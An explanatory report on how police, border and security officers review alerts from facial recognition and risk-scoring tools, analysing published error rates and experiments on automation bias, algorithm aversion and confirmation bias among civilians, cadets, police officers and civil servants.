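# How officers use AI decision tools in border control, policing and security: experiments, field evidence and oversight rules

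## How officers and machines share decisions at borders and in policing

Police forces, border agencies and airport security services use software that compares faces, sorts travellers by risk and marks suspicious shapes in X-ray images. In most of these uses, the software produces a score, a match or a flag, and an official then decides whether to stop a person, search a bag or open an investigation. This is a *hybrid decision*, and the official who must check the output before anyone acts on it is the *human reviewer*.

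Governments often defend the technology by pointing to the person who reviews its output. In its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, denies that the technology amounts to automated decision-making, arguing that officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. How reassuring this is depends on how well they decide. Most research on this question has tested members of the public taking advice from a program on a screen. Officers work under different conditions, which vary with the kind of tool.

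### A live alert in the street

*Live facial recognition* checks the faces of people walking past a camera against a watchlist. A senior officer first approves the place, the purpose and the kinds of people on the list. In London, the list usually held between about 17,000 and 18,500 people in 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*. In Western Australia, where police ran a five-month trial that year, the list held more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*.

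The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores its similarity to the template of everyone on the list. If no score reaches the threshold the police have set, the system deletes the data. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the Australian system also blurs those faces on the operator's screen, so the operator sees clearly only the people it has flagged.

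A score above the set level triggers an alert, which people then assess. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, divides this work between an operator, who runs the system, and an engagement officer, who deals with the public. They compare the camera image with the watchlist image, allowing for factors such as glare, a head covering or the algorithm itself. The engagement officer then decides whether to approach the person. Nobody can ask the person's name or look at a document until the approach. Western Australia Police Force tells the public that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and the Home Office likewise expects the officer on the spot to form reasonable grounds.

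*On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, a Straits Times report, describes two alerts that its reporter watched in Victoria, central London. After the first, officers questioned a man briefly and let him go; police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, two officers stopped a man in a grey hoodie, handcuffed him and kept him by the road until a van came. A Metropolitan Police log entry for Monday 11 May 2026 fits this account. It lists 21,464 faces and three alerts, all correct, with one arrest and two cases of "no action". If this is the same deployment, the alert for the man officers let go was counted as correct.

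Border agencies have begun to use the same live facial recognition workflow. In November 2025 the Home Office tried it at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that eight deployments scanned about 7,500 faces and led to two interventions and one arrest or other disposal. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) records no alerts in six of the eight deployments, so whoever watched the screen spent most of the time waiting.

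### A candidate list for an unknown face

In *retrospective facial recognition*, police take a stored image of an unknown person, for example from a shop camera or video doorbell, and search a database of known faces for similar ones. British forces search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament. The system returns a *candidate list* of similar faces ranked by score, and a trained operator compares them with the original image by eye. If the operator confirms a match, it goes to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and is supposed to weigh it with the rest of the evidence. The Home Office reports more than 25,000 searches a month.

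A second human check adds less safety than it seems to, because both reviewers compare the same two pictures and the second knows that the first approved the match. The person in the picture is also not there to correct a mistake. Someone wrongly picked out by a live alert can show officers a driving licence on the spot, whereas someone wrongly picked out by a retrospective search may not learn of the error until officers come to the door. Some wrongful arrests have begun this way.

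The Home Office reports that, at the settings British police use, the system found the right person in 99% of searches when that person was in the database. When the person is not in the database, any faces on the list belong to other people, some of whom may look very like the suspect. Neither reviewer can be sure which kind of search this is, so the case needs *corroboration*, which is evidence that supports the same conclusion and that police obtained independently of the machine's output. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, explains why an eyewitness may not provide it. If detectives put the machine's lookalike into an identity parade and the witness picks him, the choice reflects the same resemblance that led the machine to list him.

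### A risk flag on a traveller or a case

Risk flags are based on records rather than faces. In a typical border system, airlines send booking and passport details before a flight. Software checks them against lists of wanted people and lost documents, and may also apply rules or a statistical model to details such as route, payment and past travel. An analyst may review the results before the plane lands. The officer at the desk then sees any flag, which may come with a reason, along with the passport and the traveller. The officer can admit the traveller or send them for a longer interview and a search, which may end in refusal of entry. Caseworkers who decide on visas, detention or release similarly receive files that already have a rating.

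An officer reviewing a risk flag has much less to check it against than one reviewing a face match. A face match concerns a present fact, whether two images show the same person, and a fingerprint or an identity card can usually settle it. A risk flag is a forecast. The officer has no second picture to compare, often cannot see which detail raised the score, and may never learn whether a traveller who walked through was a smuggler. Law and agency rules also leave the officer more *discretion*, meaning freedom in deciding the case, so two officers may treat the same flag differently without either breaking a rule. An *override* is an official's recorded decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

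### Scores, thresholds and human errors

A score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that they show the same person. The *threshold*, which people choose, is the score above which the system reports a match or flag. The Metropolitan Police set theirs at 0.64 throughout the 2026 log. A higher threshold produces fewer *false alerts*, in which the system matches a passer-by to the wrong entry on the list, but more *missed matches*, in which someone on the list walks past without an alert.

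The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system at the settings police use for live searches. According to the Home Office's summary, the system had an 89% chance of picking out someone on the watchlist, so it missed about one in nine. With a watchlist of 10,000, the chance of a false alert was at most 1 in 6,000 per person. Nobody sees the missed matches in ordinary use. The College of Policing explains that a force can count them by putting its own staff on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

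Reviewers add errors of their own. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Officers seem to have shown this bias when a London system misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. The term also covers wrongly relying on the absence of an alert, as when a border officer notices a doctored visa but waves the traveller through because no flag came up. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. An operator might dismiss a correct alert because the man on the pavement has a beard but is clean-shaven in his custody photograph.

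The other two biases depend on what the officer already believes. *Confirmation bias* means accepting advice because it agrees with what one already thought, as when a detective who suspects a man finds him fourth on a candidate list and takes that as proof. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. For example, an officer might accept a weak match for a young black man but question an equally weak one for an elderly white woman.

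The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The sample is small, and errors in the system's alerts do not show whether the officers reviewing them were biased. Testing for selective adherence would require comparing how often officers accepted wrong alerts about black people and about white people.

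### Two ways of stating an error rate

Police forces usually publish false alerts as a share of all the faces that passed the camera, which is how the College of Policing defines the false alert rate. Dividing the same false alerts by the number of alerts gives a much higher figure.

Eurasia Review cites interim figures from the Western Australian trial, in which the system scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts. Eight alerts were wrong, equal to 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. The force has since published its final count, which appears below beside the London figures. The London totals for faces, false alerts and arrests come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the total for alerts comes from POST. The shares of alerts are calculated from the totals.

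| | Western Australia Police Force, June to October 2026 | Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | over 3 million |
| Alerts | 292 | 2,077 |
| Correct alerts | 283 | 2,067 |
| Wrong alerts | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong, as a share of faces | 0.00065% | 0.0003% |
| Wrong, as a share of alerts | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Arrests | 122 | 962 |

The share of faces wrongly flagged matters to someone deciding whether to walk down the street. Officers deal only with the 292 alerts, not the 1.38 million faces, so the share of alerts that are wrong matters more to them. That share was about 1 in 32 in Perth and about 1 in 208 in London.

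Why do the two forces differ by a factor of about two on the first measure and more than six on the second? Much of the answer lies in who walks past. London's cameras produced an alert for roughly every 1,450 faces and Western Australia's for every 4,700, which is unsurprising when one watchlist is about four times as long as the other. Suppose that *N* people pass, that *W* of them are on the watchlist, that the system recognises a share *r* of those, and that each of the others has a chance *f* of triggering a false alert. The share of alerts that are wrong is then

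$$\frac{f(N-W)}{f(N-W)+rW}$$

Take the laboratory's figures, *r* = 0.89 and *f* = 1/6,000, and let 12,000 people pass. If ten of them are on the list, the system should produce about nine correct alerts and two wrong ones, so 18% are wrong. If only one is on the list, it should produce about 0.9 correct alerts and the same two wrong ones, and 69% are wrong. Nothing about the machine has changed. At Holyhead the target for false alerts was 0.1% of faces, as Biometric Update notes. Across 7,500 faces that would have allowed seven or eight wrong alerts, in an operation that produced two correct ones. (It produced no wrong ones.)

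The false alert rate for a single day can also be far from the average. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police logged 7,720 faces and nine alerts, one of them false. The force recorded this as a rate of 0.01%, which is the share of all faces logged, but for the officers on duty one alert in nine was false.

The share of wrong alerts in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records that South West Londoner examined. An operator who doubted every alert would usually have been right in 2020 but almost never in 2025. The remaining errors are harder to catch because people tend to miss what they seldom see (the *low-prevalence effect*).

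Neither rate measures how well officers check alerts. Under the College of Policing definitions, a false alert counts the same whether the operator rejects it on screen or officers discover the mistake only after stopping somebody. A team that catches every false alert in the van would therefore report the same rate as a team that catches none. Operators' mistakes can also distort the machine's recorded accuracy. If an operator wrongly dismisses a correct match and the person walks on, the record will show a false alert, while a wrong match that the operator accepts will appear as a true alert if officers fail to reach the person in time.

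Measuring how well reviewers check alerts would mean counting how many of the wrong alerts they catch. The Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25 come close to this. Of the ten people falsely flagged, four were not stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none. The force does not say why the four were not stopped. Even if somebody spotted the error in all four cases, ten cases are too few to show much.

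The 2026 log has separate columns for "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" false alerts, and all 17 false alerts from January to mid-October are in the "confirmed" column. If the force uses these terms as the College does, officers caught none of the mistakes on screen and found them only after engaging with the people involved. The "unconfirmed" column may equally be empty because of a habit of whoever fills in the log. The log has visible errors, such as the entry for Uxbridge on 1 October, which gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, a hundredth of the correct figure.

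Arrest figures do not show how carefully officers review the machine's alerts. Fewer than half of London's correct alerts led to an arrest, and Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The force could answer that many were on the watchlist for other reasons, such as to let officers check whether sex offenders were meeting their court conditions. The number of arrests depends on who is on the watchlist and what officers find when they talk to them, so a careless reviewer with a good machine would make about as many arrests as a careful one.

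### What the laboratory leaves out

The published rates do not establish how well officers check, so the case for or against human review depends heavily on experiments. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sees a pair of faces or a short case file, receives a machine's suggestion and gives an answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer and can therefore count how often the volunteer follows bad advice. Several features of agency work give reason to doubt that serving officers would follow bad advice equally often.

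Every user of the Police National Database receives training from the College of Policing, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its search algorithm. Volunteers in experiments usually get a page of instructions. Training ought to help people spot errors, but it could also make them more confident without making them more accurate, or teach them that the system is nearly always right.

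Experimenters often make the machine fail in a sizeable share of trials so that they have enough errors to measure. In London, only about one in 200 of the alerts an operator sees is wrong. Because errors are so much rarer in the field, officers probably show more automation bias than the experiments find.

In a live deployment, reviewers have little time to check an alert because the person is walking away. Statewatch's *England* (2026) describes a Croydon pilot in which staff watched fixed cameras remotely and other officers made the stops, so the staff also needed time to pass on a message. This time pressure encourages reviewers to accept the alert and leave any doubts to be resolved in person. Retrospective searches in principle allow more time, but a heavy caseload can remove it.

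Officers on the street can revise their first judgment, which experiments seldom allow. An officer who glances at an alert and walks over to ask for a name may be acting sensibly, because a short conversation does little harm and will probably show whether the alert is right. An experiment that ends with a click would count the same glance as automation bias, so laboratory results may overstate the harm that live alerts cause. This argument is much weaker for retrospective searches, where the next step may be an arrest.

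Unlike volunteers in experiments, officers work under a sergeant, written procedures and sometimes an inspector. This supervision should encourage care if supervisors ask to see the evidence, but it will encourage officers to agree with the machine if they have to explain only their disagreements with it. Supervision may also be missing. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that, after auditing five forces, Britain's data protection regulator made 107 recommendations on their use of facial recognition.

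A legal duty to form their own reasonable grounds gives officers a reason to look beyond the score, and volunteers in experiments have no such duty. But officers can also reduce the duty to a formality by writing down a stock justification afterwards. After winning a court challenge in 2026, the Metropolitan Police stressed in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. This establishes that a review takes place, but not how good it is.

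Fear of blame may be the strongest pressure on officers, but whether it pushes them to follow the machine depends on the task. An officer who ignores a correct alert about a violent man will have a lot to explain if the man attacks someone that evening, while one who stops the wrong person for four minutes will usually just have to apologise. Fear of blame therefore encourages officers to follow live alerts and border risk flags. A detective who seeks an arrest on a candidate list alone runs a larger personal risk, and may become more careful or may feel reassured by having two other people's approval on file.

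Several of these features could make professionals perform either better or worse than volunteers, so neither can be assumed. Experiments and field observation help with different parts of the problem. Experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter controls when the machine is wrong. Those with serving staff also test whether training and experience change the result, though usually without a real suspect or a real complaint. Researchers who sit in the van or the control room can see how long a check takes and hear what officers say to each other about it, but they rarely know which alerts were wrong.

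Agency records cover thousands of real decisions and can show how often officials depart from a recommendation. They seldom show whether the departure was right, and agencies compile them about their own decisions. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, complains of a lack of publicly available, audited field data from live trials. Inspections can establish whether documented training and supervision happen in practice. Case files trace a single error from the first match to detention in more detail than any other source, but they mostly concern people who found out what had happened and were able to complain, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

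## Experiments on whether people follow a machine's advice

A few researchers have tested how military cadets, police officers and civil servants treat a machine's advice, using tasks similar to those given to members of the public. Their results cast doubt on an assumption often made by researchers who test the public, that officials would respond in much the same way. It is harder to say what officials do differently, partly because researchers have measured different things. Some compare each answer with a known right answer. Others set tasks with no right answer and look at whether people follow a machine more readily than a human expert, or trust it more when it agrees with them.

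### Members of the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Respondents learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft, with feedback after each. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, each partly hidden.

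After most answers, respondents saw a recommendation and could change their answers. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, so always following it would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure includes changes for the better as well as for the worse, and advice from people as well as from machines, so it does not measure automation bias. Most respondents were also in a poor position to spot bad advice, and those who were guessing had little reason to keep their first answer. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, compared with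 the 2.5 expected from guessing.

People who were better at the task switched answers less often. When the adviser was an AI, each extra aircraft a respondent had identified correctly during practice made them about 1.1 percentage points less likely to switch. Respondents were about 3.5 points more likely to switch in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as extensively tested.

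People who knew a little about AI switched more often than people who knew nothing, but the rate peaked at a moderate level of knowledge and experience and then fell, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers more inclined to accept a machine's advice, and only deeper training would reverse the effect. The evidence is thinner for experts, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents gave fully correct answers to both of the researchers' questions about AI.

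In the aircraft task, people gave an answer before they saw any advice. Officials often see the advice first. RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, shows its rating before the official confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether the order matters. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged how likely it was that defendants were guilty in three cases, of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case they read seven witness statements, all pointing to the same verdict, five clearly and two less so. They also saw an incorrect assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers showed it to 76 participants before they gave their own judgment and to the other 74 afterwards.

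Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. This is closer to automation bias in the strict sense than the switching in the aircraft task, because the witness statements gave participants good evidence that the machine was wrong. Agudo and colleagues had expected the order to matter because of *anchoring*, the habit of adjusting too little from the first piece of information one receives. They cite two earlier experiments whose results support this. Green and Chen found that people estimated defendants' risk most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing the machine's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

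Participants in the first Spanish experiment received only wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show whether people who answer before seeing the advice also ignore good advice. But if answering first makes people less likely to accept bad advice, the aircraft task probably understates how often they would accept it in a job where the machine's advice comes first. Operators of live facial recognition cannot answer first, because the alert draws their attention to the face.

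Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, compared advice from a machine with the same advice from people. They asked Dutch citizens to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. (Ordinary citizens do sit on such boards in the Netherlands.) For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told about half of them that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score and the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

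In two studies in early 2020 with 1,509 participants in total, 11.1% of those who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 10.5% of those who saw a score from consultants. About four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, which they define as a greater willingness to follow a machine than a human expert. The task had no right answer, so this result does not show that participants handled the advice well. If the score was 95% accurate, the nine in ten who disregarded it may have made the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. They may also have found a few sentences about a teacher more informative than a single number, whether it came from a machine or a person.

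In the second study, the researchers also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan surname El Amrani and 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as selective adherence, but it is weak evidence about how people use algorithms. The difference is statistically significant at the usual level only with a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and it came almost entirely from participants who saw the consultants' score. In that group, the share who dismissed her rose from 6.2% with the Dutch name to 12.9% with the Moroccan one, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who saw the algorithm's score. The gap between the two increases could be due to chance, so the study also does not establish that an algorithm's score reduces prejudice.

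### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) checked this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

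In the table below, the rates at which respondents changed their answers cover advice from both humans and AI. The last three rows cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
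| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| "Automation bias", as a share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

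Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the one described as untested, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing rather than to the advisers' performance. Relying on such claims is sensible if what an agency says about its tools is true, and officers often have little else to go on, but it would not protect them against a supplier that exaggerates.

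The clearest result is that wrong advice misled civilians more often than cadets. In the easier rounds, civilians changed a right answer to a wrong one on an AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%). These shares understate how persuasive wrong advice was because the totals, judging by their size, seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right. Dividing by only the rounds with wrong advice would roughly double both shares. They would then be close to the probabilities that Kahn and colleagues estimate from those rounds alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups: 18.2% for civilians (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for cadets (4.4% to 12.1%).

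The same problem makes the figures for algorithm aversion hard to accept. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets rejected correct advice as often as civilians did, in about 45% of rounds, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. But if the AI was right in only half the rounds, respondents would have to have rejected about nine-tenths of its correct advice. It is not credible that they began with a wrong answer and refused correction that often, least of all the cadets, who got 77% right in the practice rounds.

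This is probably because the researchers count people as following advice only if they switch to it. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer when the machine agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets and civilians each changed their answer to match correct advice in roughly a tenth of the rounds in which they received it. Since cadets had fewer mistakes to correct, they may have been more willing than civilians to accept correction.

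The paper's descriptive tables give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, which are higher than the rates in its main comparison, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, but including them would lower the rates only to about 12% and 20%, so this cannot explain most of the gap. The rates in the main comparison are close to half of those in the tables, as would be expected if the researchers had counted only switches in one direction, such as those towards wrong advice. On both measures, cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians.

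Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helps explain the difference, because all West Point cadets learn about AI and about decisions in combat, but they admit that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject a machine's wrong answer without any training in AI.

A clear difference between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on the five practice aircraft, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. But five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its effect. The same analysis adjusted for people's attitudes to AI and for their knowledge and experience of it, in which the cadets were well ahead. None of these had a detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice.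 If West Point does make cadets more resistant to bad advice, its teaching about AI may not be the reason.

Other differences between the samples make the comparison even harder to interpret. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. This is less convincing for people of university age, who took up chatbots early. The cadets also all attended one selective American institution, whereas the civilians came from nine countries, so the difference in results could come from who attends that institution rather than from training. A better test would compare new cadets with those about to graduate, in the same month.

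### Police officers and their intuitions

Police officers often have firm expectations about crime, which they can compare with a machine's advice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied how these expectations affect trust. They recruited 124 Dutch police officers through four local departments and described three incidents to them: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help seal off the area. A map showed two possible positions, and a mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

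The researchers had learned from interviews with other officers which position officers would favour from experience. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car. The system recommended the position near the motorway in some cases and the one away from it in others. It gave some officers a short reason for its choice. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7 and chose a position.

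Across 294 responses, trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched officers' professional intuition and about 4.9 when it did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they do not trust machines blindly.

The results support a milder conclusion. Officers rated their trust in even the unwelcome recommendations well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they hardly dismissed them. Based on the researchers' estimate of how trust relates to behaviour, a difference of 0.4 points would lower the odds of following the machine by only about a tenth, though disagreement may also affect choices in ways that the trust ratings miss. The groups were not perfectly balanced either. Among officers who received no explanation, those given a welcome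 recommendation had more trust in technology generally than those given an unwelcome one. The researchers consider this difference small and think the experiment itself may have caused it.

More seriously, the analysis does not include a comparison with officers who received no advice. The researchers had such a group but left it out because it did not bear on the hypotheses they had registered. Without it, their results cannot show how many officers changed position because of the machine's advice. If many did, officers deferred to the machine more than the trust ratings suggest.

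The scenarios had no right answer, so it is uncertain whether the officers showed confirmation bias. An officer who has attended many such robberies has good reason to doubt a system that sends him away from the motorway. Trusting a source less when it contradicts a well-founded belief is ordinary caution. It becomes a bias when the belief is wrong or the officer gives it too much weight, and the study could not detect either.

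### Civil servants after a scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to decide, partly based on nationality, which childcare benefit claims needed closer checks. Officials wrongly accused families, many of foreign descent, of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The next month, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated their school-board experiment with 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, defence, the police and other public bodies.

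The table compares all three studies. The rows on surnames combine both kinds of score and cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Citizens, February 2020 | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm produced the score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Consultants produced the score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
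| The teacher had a Dutch surname | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| The teacher had a Moroccan surname | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Civil servants followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants' score, and they were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan name. Citizens had shown no reluctance to use an algorithm and had treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more harshly.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations. Civil servants may have learned through their work to resist prejudice, although other research has found plenty of discrimination among professionals. They may have wanted to look good, since the survey came from a panel with links to the government. Or the scandal may have changed their behaviour. The researchers favour this last explanation, and their data give it some support. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for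 an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm (6.9%) and the consultants (8.8%) was smaller and could easily be chance.

Citizens did the task only before the scandal and civil servants only after it, so the effect of being a civil servant cannot be separated from the effect of the news. However, civil servants followed the consultants' score almost as often as citizens had, so the two groups differed mainly in how they treated the algorithm. This hints at a reaction to the scandal more than at a general difference between officials and the public. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may not have lasted. They report results only for the panel as a whole, so it is unclear whether police officers reacted in the same way as, say, water board staff.

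### Whether explanations help

The Dutch police study offers little support for the common hope that officers will make better use of a machine's advice if it gives reasons. Average trust in recommendations that went against officers' intuition was 4.73 without a reason and 4.98 with one, and trust in recommendations that agreed with their intuition was about 5.25 either way. Selten and colleagues could not distinguish the overall effect from chance. They say a larger sample might reveal a small effect, but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

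More detailed explanations did no better. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no experience of predictive policing to choose crime hotspots with the help of an AI assistant. Some participants saw only the assistant's choice, while others also saw an explanation as text, a graphic or both. The explanations included a confidence score, the weight of each factor, a similar past case and the sources of uncertainty, whereas those in the earlier police study gave only a single reason. Participants also read notes like those officers keep, with information from other parts of the police, which they could compare with the recommendation.

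Combining text and graphics increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations helped either group judge when the system deserved trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues report that participants often fell into confirmation bias. Only 12 retired officers took part, about three for each of the four versions of the task, so the findings on experts are close to anecdotal. (Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of the debate over the EU's AI Act.) The result for the 180 lay participants is firmer and agrees with the lack of a clear effect among the 124 serving officers.

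Research on other tasks is mixed. Among the earlier studies that Selten and colleagues cite, one found that explanations helped people notice a program's mistakes, while another found that they could persuade people to follow wrong recommendations. These findings can both be true. An explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it isn't independent evidence that the recommendation is right. For example, an explanation that robbers often flee by motorway gives the officer no new information about where these robbers went. An explanation can expose a mistake only if the officer can check part of it, as when it relies on a road being open that the officer knows is closed. Otherwise, it mostly makes the advice sound more reasonable.

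Getting people to check advice for themselves seems more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti report that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Asking for the official's own judgment first, as in the Spanish experiments, is an easy way to do this where the work allows it.

### Automation bias or confirmation bias

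The cadet experiment and the Dutch police study cannot settle whether automation bias or confirmation bias is the greater danger among officials, because each could detect only one of them. In the cadets' aircraft task, the researchers recorded automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong answer. If a cadet mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, saw the AI make the same mistake and kept the answer, that would look like confirmation bias, but the researchers would not have counted it because the cadet had not switched. In the police study, the researchers knew whether the machine's advice matched an officer's likely intuition, but not whether either was right.

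A better experiment would use tasks with known answers and ask people to answer before they see the advice. It would then separate cases where wrong advice contradicts a right answer from cases where it supports a wrong one. People with automation bias would abandon their right answers, while people with confirmation bias would keep them but grow more certain of their wrong answers when the advice supported them, and stop looking for more evidence.

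The same officer could well show both biases, depending on the task. People seem to rely on a machine when they cannot judge well for themselves, but if they already have an opinion, they seem to judge the machine by it. The civilians in the aircraft task, who were close to guessing, were the most easily swayed. Cadets, who could usually identify the aircraft, kept to their own answers more often, and police officers trusted advice somewhat more when it matched their experience. If this is right, officers' resistance to bad advice depends on how much they know about the particular question, and their professional status alone offers little protection. An experienced detective might resist bad advice about an escape route but accept it about the risk score of a traveller he has never met. Experience may also help less than officers expect when they compare unfamiliar faces.

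Only one experiment suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias, and it tested trainees, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. None of these studies measured how often serving police officers or border guards follow advice known to be wrong. The evidence for confirmation bias among officers is more direct because it comes from serving staff, but the effect was modest and might partly reflect sound judgment. Confirmation bias would also fit with the resistance to predictive tools that researchers have observed in police forces.

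Confirmation bias would be a particular problem for human review. An officer with firm expectations will catch many of the machine's mistakes, but not the ones officers would make themselves. These may be common, because systems learn from records of past police work and can reproduce the same biases. Selten and colleagues point out that if developers remove a bias from a system, its recommendations will contradict officers who still have that bias, and those officers may trust it less.

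Another weakness of these experiments is that the answers had no consequences for anyone. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of how well they did. The ease of disagreeing could by itself make officials look more independent than they are, because rejecting a machine's advice in a vignette takes one click, while in an office it takes time and may require a written reason.

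In the experiment, fewer than one civil servant in ten followed a score that conflicted with a written evaluation. In the Dutch benefits scandal, tax officials reviewed by hand the claims that the algorithm had flagged, and could ask families for more information, yet they still accused many innocent people. The country's data protection authority found discrimination in both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to use a high override rate in a survey to predict behaviour at work.

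The aircraft experiments did not cover errors of omission, although border officers encounter a missing flag far more often than a wrong one. Respondents could not revisit their answers when no recommendation appeared, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people become less vigilant when a machine gives no recommendation.

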